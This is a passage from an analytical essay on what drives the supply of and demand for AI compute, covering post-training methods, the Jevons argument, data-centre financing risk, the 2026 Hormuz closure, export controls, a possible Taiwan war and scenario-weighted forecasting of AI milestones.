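The effect of new training methods on demand for compute is harder to judge, because they can reduce the compute in a final run while a developer's total keeps rising. GPT-5 is the clearest example. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training alone. That is more than three times the compute of the 90-day run on 100,000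 H100s calculated earlier. GPT-5 instead probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months before.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million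 of post-training without these methods.

This explains how GPT-5 could use less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get something better still. According to Epoch AI, that would have required more post-training data than OpenAI had, and more experiments than it had time or compute for, since trial runs on a large model are slow and expensive. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness there as "a big disaster". Doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller model was the quicker way for OpenAI to respond.

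These savings do not last if developers keep expanding the new stage. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If pre-training stayed at 100 units, the run would grow as follows.

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

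For the first four months the total barely changes, although post-training grows tenfold. By the end of the year the run is eleven times its original size. Few developers could sustain that pace, and Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that it could not last much beyond another year. Still, the table shows why training compute can seem to stagnate and then grow rapidly without any news about chips.

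In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Data centre construction continued, so more compute became available for each run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a lack of good training data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this. It also noted that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

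### Cheaper AI and the Jevons argument

In January 2025 investors briefly feared that better methods would shrink the market for chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, losing roughly $590 billion in market value. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, had put V3's final training run at 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example takes 77 times as many chip-hours.

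DeepSeek's report said that its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Those made up most of the developer's R&D compute spending in all three cases that Denain and Wu examined, so comparing the figure with an American company's total budget exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. But some of the advantage was real, which raised the question of whether cheaper AI reduces demand for chips.

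Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. Whether the same happens with AI depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

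Suppose better methods let each unit of compute do *a* times as many tasks. If the price of compute is *p* and competition passes the saving on to customers, a task costs *p*/*a*. Customers then buy a number of tasks proportional to (*p*/*a*)^(−*ε*), and each task needs 1/*a* as much compute as before. Total compute use, *X*, is therefore

$$X \propto p^{-\varepsilon}\, a^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

At a constant price of compute, greater efficiency raises total use only if the elasticity *ε* is above 1. If efficiency improves tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, customers run about 32 times as many tasks and use 3.2 times as much compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, they run 3.2 times as many tasks and use about a third as much compute.

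In the short run, the number of working chips is nearly fixed, so rents have to adjust. With *X* held constant, the same formula implies that rents would slightly more than double in the first case and fall by 90% in the second. The fall in Nvidia's share price makes sense if investors thought the second case was at all likely.

Spending has since risen, as Nadella suggested it would. The four largest cloud companies increased capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. The rent on an H100 fell from around $2 an hour in 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, a small decline given how much new and better capacity opened in that time. SemiAnalysis considers the rapid adoption of open models in late 2025 an early sign of the shortage that followed, and those models appeal to users largely because they are cheap.

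None of this proves that the elasticity is above 1. Models also became more capable over those two years, and people found new uses for them, especially agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Both changes would have raised demand even if prices had not moved. SemiAnalysis itself describes demand in 2026 as "relatively inelastic (for now)", because customers who get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they spend on them will keep paying as prices rise.

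Taken literally, that description counts against the Jevons argument. The formula uses the same *ε* for buyers' response to more expensive compute and to more efficient models. If buyers hardly cut back when rents double, they should hardly run more tasks when the cost per task halves, and efficiency gains would free up chips. The two views are compatible if elasticity is low over months and high over years, since companies need time to reorganise their work around a cheaper tool. In that case, a large efficiency gain could reduce demand for compute for a few quarters before increasing it.

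The argument also applies better to inference, where customers decide how many tasks to run, than to training, where the developer decides what to do with a method that needs less compute. OpenAI used the savings from its new methods to release a cheaper model sooner, and its total R&D spending rose anyway. Rivals could likewise have used DeepSeek's methods to train smaller models or to get better results from runs of the same size.

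### How a financing bust would work

Many data centres are built with borrowed money. A developer agrees to rent a site for several years, and a cloud provider uses that agreement to get a loan and build the site. The developer expects to pay the rent from future revenue or with money from investors, including Gulf funds. If returns disappoint, lenders ask for higher interest or refuse to lend. The weakest cloud providers then stop ordering chips, developers can no longer sign for new sites, and chip deliveries fall about a year later.

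By late November 2026, investors were treating this as a real possibility. The Nasdaq index fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, and Croucher estimates that its companies lost over $4 trillion in market value. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*. Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public at $83 the week before, traded as low as $73.85.

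Some of the causes had little to do with AI's returns. Democrats, who are expected to regulate the industry more strictly, had won the midterm elections, the government had proposed new tariffs, and Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job over a scandal. The investor Michael Burry, who had warned about AI stocks, wrote in a post that anyone who blamed the scandal and politics was "not thinking hard enough" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Stocks Extend Neocloud Selloff As Anthropic IPO Rally Fades*).

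He has a good case on credit. New debt issued worldwide for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached record highs. A European Central Bank review that Croucher cites found that most big American cloud companies had spent more cash than they generated during the year.

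The interest rate can decide whether a data centre gets built. SemiAnalysis says that a cloud provider with a four- or five-year contract from a large customer typically locks in an annual percentage return in the teens. The provider then makes a good profit if it borrows at 7% but probably loses money if it borrows at 18%. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) points out that CoreWeave pays 7% on 96% of its existing debt because customers with strong credit ratings back that debt. The higher rate threatens new projects that lack such customers.

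Smaller cloud providers are more exposed. Nebius plans capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, at least twelve times the revenue it expects for 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low*. The article also reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes AI servers, said its financing arm had not lent to such providers.

Anthropic's commitments show how a shortfall in revenue could affect the rest of the industry. An amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, and would have to grow by about half to cover that $70.7 billion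 alone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that the obligations last for years while customers can leave whenever they like.

The best argument against a bust is that spending on the use of AI is still rising. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and it kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168%, and its customers had contracted for a further $132.5 billion. GPU rental prices held up even as share prices fell. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November the B200's price rose 4.7%, to $9.52 an hour. Prices for the H100 and H200 also rose, though the newer B300's fell 5.7%.

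Chip rents, however, are better evidence about demand from users than about construction. A credit squeeze that stops new data centres also supports rents, because it makes existing chips scarcer. The price data make it unlikely that demand for AI had collapsed by November, but they are consistent with either a continuing boom or the start of a building slump caused by lenders. Croucher calls the sell-off a verdict on how companies finance AI, which fits the evidence better than a verdict on the technology.

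Strong borrowers could also still raise money. Elon Musk said in the autumn that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres. Despite the fall in borrowing, Parekh expects the industry to build what it has planned, but more slowly. On this evidence, weak cloud providers will most likely cancel or postpone sites while the largest companies carry on. A general halt would require the big cloud companies to cut their own budgets, which in October they still planned to raise.

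### Contracts that would delay a fall

Minimum-payment contracts would do the most to slow a bust. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion on similar terms, bringing the three minimums to $276.2 billion. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus described $518 billion in spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

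The SpaceX contract gives much less protection. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May, it was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore stop paying within months if it ran short of money, and SpaceX could take back Colossus 1 just as quickly if it wanted the capacity for its own models.

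Long leases between developers and smaller cloud providers fall in between. SemiAnalysis says that in many of them, a large cloud company signs the lease and rents the capacity to the developer. If the developer failed, the cloud company would still owe the rent and could use the chips itself or rent them to someone else, so the compute would probably stay in service.

Even the firmest contracts do not fully protect a developer's compute plans. Anthropic pays the three big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so if a builder cannot finance a site, the site never opens and the minimum payment does not help. Existing compute is therefore much safer than planned compute. Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in financing, released in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, so a construction delay could cut off money as well as chips. A contract also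 binds a developer only while it can pay, and in a severe enough bust, creditors would renegotiate.

Because of minimum payments, a disappointing year for revenue could temporarily increase the compute available for R&D. If Anthropic's customers left but it still had enough cash to meet its commitments, it would be paying for idle chips, and running experiments or a larger training run on them would cost little extra. This could continue for as long as the cash lasted. The reduction in compute would come later, because the company would stop signing contracts for capacity it would otherwise have received in 12 to 18 months.

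## What suddenly changes the supply of compute

Even a developer with cash and signed contracts needs other companies to make, house and power its chips. Those companies were already short of capacity in early 2026, when a war cut off part of the world's supply of gas and helium.

### From wafer to working chip

AI chips are made in fabs, factories that build circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other companies design, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to the transcript of *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). On that schedule, a fab approved that month would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

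Some extra wafers will come sooner, because TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one and already had other fabs under way. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that new 3-nanometre fabs should start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, followed by others in Tainan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in 2027.

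Advanced packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of memory. TSMC dominates this step too, with its CoWoS method. Wei said in October that demand for CoWoS still exceeded supply, although TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year. A Morgan Stanley analyst said on the April call that some AI customers were considering Intel's rival method.

The memory is a special kind called high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that a shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780% above the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third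 quarter* (2026). Such profits give memory makers a strong reason to expand, but they need new fabs to do it.

Packaged chips need a data centre, which takes a year or more to build and needs power. In the United States, grid connections are so slow that developers are planning gas plants on site. About a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building, according to the IEA. A reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster than a grid connection at scale.

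The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. OpenAI's compute per watt has been improving by about a third annually. If that held for everyone, the world's AI compute could grow only about 1.6-fold a year, far below the recent 2.5-fold trend in chip sales. But the IEA projection is probably too low for forecasting compute, because the same method gives a doubling of compute in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled.

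Because a working chip needs all of these inputs, the scarcest one sets the pace. If each term below is the number of chips that the year's supply of that input would allow, deliveries are

$$D = \min(D_{\text{wafers}},\ D_{\text{packaging}},\ D_{\text{memory}},\ D_{\text{power}})$$

An alarming disruption to one input may not affect the supply of compute if another input is scarcer. Suppose there are enough wafers for 40 million H100-equivalents, packaging for 36 million, memory for 32 million and power for 35 million. Memory then limits deliveries to 32 million. If an earthquake destroys a tenth of the wafers, deliveries don't change, because the remaining wafers are enough for 36 million. If it destroys a tenth of the memory, deliveries fall by 3.2 million. Real supply chains are more flexible than this, since designers can use less memory per chip and companies hold stocks.

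### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, most shipping through it stopped. That blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and around a third of its helium, most of which comes from Qatar. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%.

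Josh You rated the risk to each part of the AI supply chain in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), assuming that the strait would stay closed for many more months.

| Part of the chain | Cause of disruption | Risk | Importance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres elsewhere in Asia and in Europe | Energy | Medium | Medium |
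| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution | High | Medium to high |

Fabs have a low rating because electricity costs little compared with the value of the chips they make. This holds even though Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and TSMC alone used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. At the average industrial price, TSMC's 25,000 gigawatt-hours would have cost about $3 billion. Josh You puts that at under 3% of TSMC's revenue. The share is closer to 3.3% on 2024 revenue of about $90 billion, but both figures are small enough to support the low rating.

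If electricity takes a share *s* of revenue and the operating margin is *m*, the price of power can rise to

$$1 + \frac{m}{s}$$

times its old level before profit disappears. With a margin of 50% and a share of 3.3%, that is about 16 times. TSMC could also pass the cost on. In Josh You's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000, pays its suppliers $10,000, and they spend $5,000 making it. The buyer is paying eight times the cost of production, so there is a lot of profit to absorb an energy shock before anyone stops making chips.

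Rationing was a bigger danger than high prices, because a government that runs out of gas may cut off factories no matter how much they offer to pay. He thought Taiwan and South Korea would protect their fabs and ration other businesses first, and that the United States might step in to keep Taiwan supplied.

The helium argument is similar. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, and the semiconductor industry accounts for 24% of world consumption, according to one estimate he cites. If a third of supply disappears and chipmakers keep everything they had, all other users lose about 43% of theirs. That is a severe cut for hospitals and laboratories, but chipmakers would mostly outbid them. Josh You was less confident here, because he knew less about helium and moving it to new buyers can be difficult.

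He considered working data centres safe for the same reason as fabs. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for over $15,000. Planned data centres are more exposed because their owners have not yet spent the money. Cloud companies earn thinner margins than Nvidia or TSMC, and he thought a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia. American projects were insulated because the country's LNG export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't outbid Americans for more of its gas.

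The war involving Iran threatened both the Gulf's data centres and its investment in AI. Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon data centres in the region and threatened Stargate UAE, a site being built for OpenAI that may eventually reach 5 GW. Josh You doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, so he was more concerned about losing its investment. Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, and Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the Middle East could supply "$100B or more". Lost oil revenue could reduce that amount. But Gulf investment in AI comes to tens of billions of dollars a year, in an industry that may soon spend over $1 trillion, and Josh You concluded that the war "won't be a huge deal for the AI sector".

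### What happened after April

The strait stayed mostly closed, so this was a fair test of the forecast. A truce in June broke down when American strikes resumed on 8 July. Before the war, about 86 LNG tankers left the Gulf each month. None left in March and about 17 left in September, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026). Qatar shipped 18 cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 a year earlier. Its loadings had recovered to about half the pre-war level by November, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

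Chip production kept growing anyway. In April, with the strait closed, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30% in dollar terms. It raised that forecast to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Revenue can rise because of prices as well as volume, but the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments also doubled in the third quarter, which higher prices cannot explain.

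TSMC also raised its investment budget during the closure, to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and announced another $100 billion for Arizona. It mentioned no disruption from the war in its prepared remarks for the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Three months earlier, its prepared remarks had covered helium stocks, multiple suppliers and Taiwan's gas, which the government had then secured only through May.

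The result for helium is more striking because Asia's chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. In March, another Tom's Hardware article, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, reported price rises of 40% to 100% and warned that the shortage would affect fabs within weeks.

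South Korea had said its reserves would last through June. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for all three, even though China had temporarily banned its own exports. So the replacement supply arrived at about the time South Korea's reserves would have run out.

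About 30% of the world's helium supply was still unavailable in November. The chemist Sophia Hayes said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. TSMC's results are better evidence than one expert's impression. The same article reports that one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a much smaller chipmaker in Minnesota. The most profitable companies were the best protected, as Josh You had expected.

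His forecast for planned data centres is harder to check, because so much else changed. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 rents on one-year contracts rose by 65 cents an hour, or about $5,700 a year per GPU. Doubling the cost of electricity would add about $1,000 a year to the cost of running each one. Josh You had said that rising rents could keep marginal projects viable, and for operators who could charge the new rates, the increase more than covered the higher cost of energy. The delays in 2026, such as the one at Microsoft's supplier IREN in Texas, mostly had other causes.

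The effect on Gulf capital is also unclear. The International Monetary Fund expected Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6% in 2026, the worst result in the Gulf, according to Semafor's *Qatar eyes return of gas exports*. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates matter more to AI developers, and both can send some oil around the strait by pipeline. By September, Middle Eastern crude exports were back to 16.3 million barrels a day, 84% of the February level. The funds' income therefore fell and then partly recovered. They could also sell other assets to keep investing in AI, so their income is weak evidence of how much they invested.

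### Which losses matter

The Hormuz case suggests asking whether any lost input is cheap relative to the value of the chips that depend on it, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. Electricity and helium were both cheap for chipmakers. Helium had a second large source in the United States, and gas buyers could replace at least part of their lost supply.

Even when a buyer can replace lost fuel, the price of the replacement matters. Pakistan and Bangladesh spent about $1.9 billion replacing cancelled Qatari gas, more than double what the original cargoes would have cost, according to Semafor's *LNG shipments start moving through Hormuz in long road to recovery* (2026). A doubling of that kind is a crisis for an ordinary power station, where fuel is a large part of the cost, but amounts to a few per cent of revenue for TSMC.

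High-bandwidth memory is a large part of the cost of an AI chip, and all three suppliers are short of it. That shortage arose without a war, and it probably limited compute in 2026 more than the closure of the strait did. The harm from a shortage also depends on whether stocks last until a new supplier delivers. Fabs came through this helium shortage without visible harm, but it could have stopped them if they had held only two weeks of stock.

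### When governments change the supply

Export controls can stop a buyer from getting chips even if it can outbid everyone else. American controls on AI chips have changed direction several times. In October 2023 the government barred sales to China of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous year's rules. In April 2025 it required a licence for the replacement, the weaker H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In January 2026 the government reversed course again and opened the way for sales of the far more powerful H200.

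Each change affected the supply available to Chinese developers almost overnight, but not the compute they already had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, fourteen months after the ban. Buyers who expect a rule can also order early. When they do, their purchases jump before the rule and collapse after it, while the compute they have in use changes much more smoothly.

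Export controls also affect who gets compute more than how much the world has. When factories are running at full capacity, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to someone else, or its memory and packaging go into a different chip. An H200 shipped to China under licence in 2026 used memory that American developers also wanted, so licences increased China's supply but slightly reduced America's. Chinese developers can replace some of the compute they lose to controls by renting from foreign clouds, as long as the rules allow it.

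A pause in issuing permits takes longer to affect the supply of compute. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause affects only sites that would have opened a year or more later, and the size of the effect depends on how long the pause lasts and whether developers have alternatives. Some can move to another state, where they join another queue, or build their own gas plant, which requires scarce turbines. If memory is still the tightest limit when those sites would have opened, a short pause might not reduce the world's compute at all. It could still hurt a developer that had planned a training run around one large Texas site.

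### Shocks that raise supply

Compute supply usually rises less suddenly than it falls, because building capacity takes longer than destroying it. The quickest increases come from redirecting existing capacity. A slump in smartphones, for example, can free chip production for AI. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4% in the second, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% in each quarter. Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. TSMC can move work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, so some of the capacity phone makers no longer use could go to AI customers within months.

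Peace can also restore supply quickly where the equipment is intact. QatarEnergy told buyers it could reach half its output within a month of the strait fully reopening and 80% a month after that. The rest depends on repairing two damaged units, which will take about three years according to Qatar's energy minister and could take five by the company's earlier estimate. But extra gas and helium would add few chips, since neither was the scarcest input, and would mostly make chips slightly cheaper to produce.

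An increase in memory output would do more, until something else became the constraint. In the made-up example above, 10% more memory would raise deliveries from 32 million to 35 million H100-equivalents, at which point power would be the limit. Wei seems to worry about power too. He said in October that TSMC had sent staff to the United States to check whether its customers' data centres would have the power to run its chips, and that the answers had been encouraging.

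### A war over Taiwan

Almost all leading AI chips come from TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. If production there stopped, few of these chips would be available, even to the highest bidder. Taiwan and South Korea each have about 18% of the world's semiconductor capacity, but Taiwan's share understates the risk because most of that capacity makes older or simpler chips.

TSMC's fabs in Arizona would keep some production going if they survived the war's other disruptions. But the first American fab for 3-nanometre chips will not start volume production until the third quarter of 2027, and in October NOWnews reported that TSMC was still evaluating advanced packaging capacity in the United States. Until that capacity exists at scale, few places could package Arizona's wafers, and the packaging shortage could limit deliveries more than wafer output would.

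Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips. Tesla has signed up with Samsung, and Wei calls Intel a formidable competitor. Neither could simply take over TSMC's orders, because a chip designed for one company's process needs reworking for another's, and neither has enough spare capacity for the whole industry. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic estimate, in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

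The twenty-month estimate looks optimistic if it covers replacing TSMC's volume as well as its technology. New fabs would take three to five years to build and ramp up, by Wei's figures. He has an interest in telling customers that there are "no shortcuts", but TSMC's own schedules in Arizona and Japan are consistent with what he says, and a war would make equipment and materials harder to get.

Even a 20-month halt in deliveries would greatly reduce the supply of compute. Suppose deliveries had been growing 2.5-fold a year and the war stopped them at the end of 2027, with 109 million H100-equivalents working. In late August 2029 the stock would still be 109 million, about a fifth of the roughly 555 million it would have reached without the war. This somewhat overstates the loss, because chips already shipped would continue to come into use for a quarter or two, and Samsung, Intel and the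 fabs in Arizona would still produce some chips. But the loss could be larger if fighting spread to South Korea's memory fabs or to the sea routes that supply them.

The essay reports that Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an invasion a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. These odds imply that if 2027 ended without an invasion, the chance of one in the next two years would be about 19%. They deserve little weight. The essay's writer thinks 22% is a bit too high and has bet against it. The odds are also at least several months old, since the essay gives Xi Jinping's age as 72 and he turned 73 in June 2026.

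A blockade could also stop the supply of chips without an invasion, by keeping finished chips on the island and fuel away from it. The markets behind those invasion odds probably don't count a blockade, and other markets that the essay cites gave limited conflicts a higher probability. China might also use the threat of a blockade to gain better access to Taiwan's chips, in which case production would continue but the chips would go to different buyers.

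China would also lose compute in a war, because it depends on Taiwan for many of its chips. The essay argues that the United States might therefore keep its relative lead even as everyone's progress slowed. That depends on how quickly American and Chinese fabs could expand, which the essay describes as very uncertain.

Forecasts of AI progress rarely include these shocks. The essay points out that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published overall forecasts that did not mention a conflict over Taiwan. Its writer does not object to leaving such shocks out of a model, but wants forecasters to say when they have done so and how likely they think the shocks are.

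## How a forecast conditional on a scenario is built

To account for a possible war or credit bust, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each scenario and weight it by how likely the scenario is. Each is a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an outcome if a stated event or scenario happens.

The following example uses invented numbers. For each of three compute scenarios, a forecaster estimates the chance that AI reaches some milestone by the end of 2029.

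| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of the milestone by 2029 in that scenario | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Slower growth | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Supply interruption | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

Each contribution is the product of the two numbers before it. With *M* for the milestone and *S* for the scenarios, the total is

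$$P(M) = \sum_i P(S_i)\,P(M \mid S_i)$$

This works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. A year in which lenders retreat and TSMC also loses a fab has to go in one row or the other, and a year in which developers choose to stop training has to fit in a row too.

In this table, disagreement about how likely an interruption is affects the total more than disagreement about how severe it would be. If bad news from the Taiwan Strait leads the forecaster to raise the chance of an interruption to 30% and lower continued growth to 40%, the total falls to 42%. If the forecaster ignores interruptions and scales up the other two rows, the total rises to 53%. With the table's original probabilities, the total would still be 48% even if an interruption ruled out the milestone completely.

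Forecasters should find the overall median date by combining the scenarios' probabilities for each year, not by averaging the scenarios' median dates. Suppose the median date for the milestone is 2028 with continued growth, 2031 with slower growth and 2045 after an interruption. The average of these dates, weighted by the probability of each scenario, is about 2031, but the overall chance of the milestone reaches 50% by the end of 2029. The unlikely interruption makes the average more than a year later but barely changes the median.

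### Learning that compute fell and making it fall

Somebody who gives the milestone a 40% chance "if compute growth slows" could mean two things. They might mean what they would believe on hearing that growth had slowed. Or they might mean what would happen if something slowed it and left everything else alone. Statisticians write the two as

$$P(M \mid \text{low compute}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(M \mid do(\text{low compute}))$$

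where *do* marks a change imposed from outside. The two can differ a lot, because compute usually falls for a reason. If customers leave because AI agents keep making mistakes, developers lose revenue and buy fewer chips. But the forecaster also learns that AI is harder to make useful than it seemed, which would be bad news for the milestone even if somebody replaced every missing chip.

A second invented example separates the two effects. The forecaster is unsure whether AI products will keep improving or disappoint, and thinks compute is much more likely to fall if they disappoint.

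| State of AI | Probability | Chance that compute falls | Chance of the milestone with normal compute | Chance of the milestone with reduced compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products keep improving | 70% | 10% | 65% | 50% |
| Products disappoint | 30% | 80% | 25% | 15% |

Before any news, these numbers give the milestone a chance of about 50%. Now suppose an earthquake destroys enough chips to reduce compute. Earthquakes are equally likely in both states, so the 70% and 30% stand, and the chance becomes

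$$0.70 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.15 \approx 40\%$$

If compute falls for one of the usual reasons instead, the forecaster has to revise the first column as well. The probability that compute falls is 31%, and disappointing products account for 24 of those 31 percentage points. So if compute falls, AI is 77% likely to be disappointing, and the chance of the milestone drops to 23%. The loss of chips lowers the forecast by about 10 points in both cases. Here, the fall in demand lowers it by another 17 because it is evidence that AI is disappointing.

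The cause of a fall in compute therefore matters as much as its size. In November 2026, lenders were retreating while chip rents held up and Anthropic's revenue kept rising. A fall that started with lenders would be less bad news about AI than one that started with customers cancelling. Anthropic's surge early in the year was good news about AI, so it should have shortened timelines by more than the extra chips alone would have. A safety pause can reduce compute and still be good news about capabilities, if the developer stops because its model has become more capable than it expected.

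A forecaster who has already lowered a forecast of AI progress because of weak products would count the same evidence twice by lowering it again when those products lead to weak chip orders. Historical data can mislead in a similar way. Investors put money where progress is fast, so a simple correlation between past spending and past progress will tend to overstate how much a forced cut in spending would slow progress.

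### Would a war over Taiwan shorten timelines?

A war over Taiwan resembles the earthquake if China attacks for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this is quite possible, because a conflict could start before either government sees advanced AI as decisive. Its outbreak would then be very weak evidence about how close advanced AI was.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, think AI itself makes war more likely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. A government that saw a rival about to build it might fear for its economy and its army, and would have little time to act. If they are right, the outbreak of a war would also be evidence that AGI was near. A forecast conditional on war would therefore still move AGI later because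 of the lost chips, but by less than that loss alone would imply.

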